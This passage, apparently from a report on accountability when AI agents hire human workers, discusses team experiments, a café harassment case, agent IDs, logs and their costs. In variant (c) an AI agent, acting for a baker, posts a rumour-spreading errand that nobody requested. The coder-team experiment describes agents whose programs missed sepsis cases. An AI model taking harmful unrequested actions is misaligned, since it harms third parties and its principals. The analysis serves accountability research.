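The researchers then tried several remedies. Having the AI agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team in the sepsis task.

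| Change to the team | Increase in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 points |

The averages hide differences between models. The group chat partly helped with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, while the safety lead alone gave uneven results with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Only using both together worked reliably. This was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, although it closed only part of the gap with Opus 4.6.

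To find out why the safety lead helped, the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This reduced the lead's advantage from 26.4 points to 6.4, which suggests that having a lead helped mainly by getting those things done. This explanation is less certain than the improvement. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts, and it had to quote evidence. But the researchers had told it how each run turned out, which could have influenced it. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

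These teams included no people, and all the AI agents in a team ran on the same model, shared goals and could access the same files. A hired worker has only one errand and can't cancel the others, so making that worker the safety lead would create a scapegoat. The role would have to go to someone who can see all the listings and stop them, such as a named employee of the company using the AI agent, or a reviewer at the marketplace. In work on human organizations, Thompson also recommends appointing someone in advance to look for flaws. The experiment makes that advice more plausible for hiring chains but can't show how much a person in the role would achieve.

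Whether someone can recognize the harm also depends on its kind. A coder who tested the sepsis program could see the patients it missed, and a reviewer could recognize the rumour listing in variant (c) as harmful. In variant (b), there may be nothing to recognize, because each errand matches its listing.

### The café with the records in place

The table below assumes that the user's AI agent has an ID, the user has signed a credential under a verified name, and RentAHuman requires a stated purpose and keeps its records. It also assumes that an investigator can get the agent's log and that nobody has forged or stolen anything.

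| Question | Variant (b), the harasser | Variant (c), the rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Who posted the listings? | One AI agent, acting for a named user | One AI agent, acting for the baker |
| Did a person authorize it to hire? | Yes, the user signed the credential | Yes, the baker signed the credential |
| Who thought of the errand? | The AI agent, from the user's question | The AI agent, without any request for a rumour |
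| Was the errand within the limits? | Yes | Yes, if the credential limits only spending; no, if it allows only observation |
| What did the worker learn? | The task and a false reason | The task and whatever reason the AI agent gave |
| What did the user mean to happen? | Unknown, unless the user revealed it | The log shows no wish for a rumour, which is not proof that there was none |

The owner would benefit most in variant (b). RentAHuman could give the police one verified user on the first day, instead of a display name and perhaps five unrelated accounts. If the owner had received threats from the same person, the case might be nearly complete. Without such evidence, the police would have the name of someone who paid for five legal errands and claims to be a worried supplier.

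The records would be just as complete in variant (a), where the worried supplier is telling the truth. An owner who learned that the baker had sent five people to study the café might well assume the baker meant harm.

In variant (c), the records could show that the baker did not ask for the rumour and help the owner demand a quick correction. A credential that allowed only observation might also change who pays. If RentAHuman had accepted the rumour listing despite that limit, the café could argue that the marketplace had ignored a clear warning. The baker could make the same argument, though it would be weaker if the AI agent had described the errand as a survey.

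### Costs and ways around the scheme

Chan and colleagues warn that an ID can expose a user even if it contains no name. The times and details of an AI agent's activities may be enough to identify the person behind it, and businesses could follow a long-lived ID from site to site, as they do with cookies. Governments could also force companies to reveal the users of particular AI systems. A journalist, or a tenant checking on a landlord, might have good reasons to hire someone without leaving a permanent record.

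Retaining logs would further reduce workers' privacy. In YeckehZaare's audit, nearly a third of the tasks already asked for something that identified the worker, and the logs would add a history of where each worker had been and when.

A more trusted system can also make mistakes harder to challenge. If an attacker used the baker's credential, the signature would make the baker look guilty, and few bakers could explain to the police how the theft had worked. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that investigators never treat an ID as the only or conclusive evidence. A marketplace could notify the user of every new listing, so that the user could report a false one the same day.

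Strict identity checks would exclude people without papers. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official proof of identity, and many others, including some refugees and migrants, have documents that a foreign company may not accept. Short errands could be one of the few kinds of paid work open to them. Checking requesters more thoroughly than workers would be fairer, since requesters decide what the errand is.

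Checks on requesters could exclude people too. Chan and colleagues would let AI systems without IDs keep using services, perhaps with limits on how much they can do. That seems sensible for most purposes, but the five errands in the café case cost only about $25 in total, so any limit high enough for ordinary users would also allow the harasser's requests.

Some users will stay outside the scheme. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, with no company to issue an ID or keep a log. A marketplace could still require a signed credential from the user, whichever model the AI agent ran on. But that wouldn't stop a harasser from moving to a foreign site with no such rule, or from recruiting through a messaging app, as the organizers of the London arson attacks did. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognize one another's registrations, as they do for companies,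 but acknowledge that such agreements are difficult and slow.

Governments have some influence over foreign sites that pay workers through local banks, because those sites have to satisfy the banks. Cryptocurrency weakens that influence. Of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected, 13 were priced in cryptocurrency, and an investigator who traces such a payment may reach a digital wallet with no name attached.
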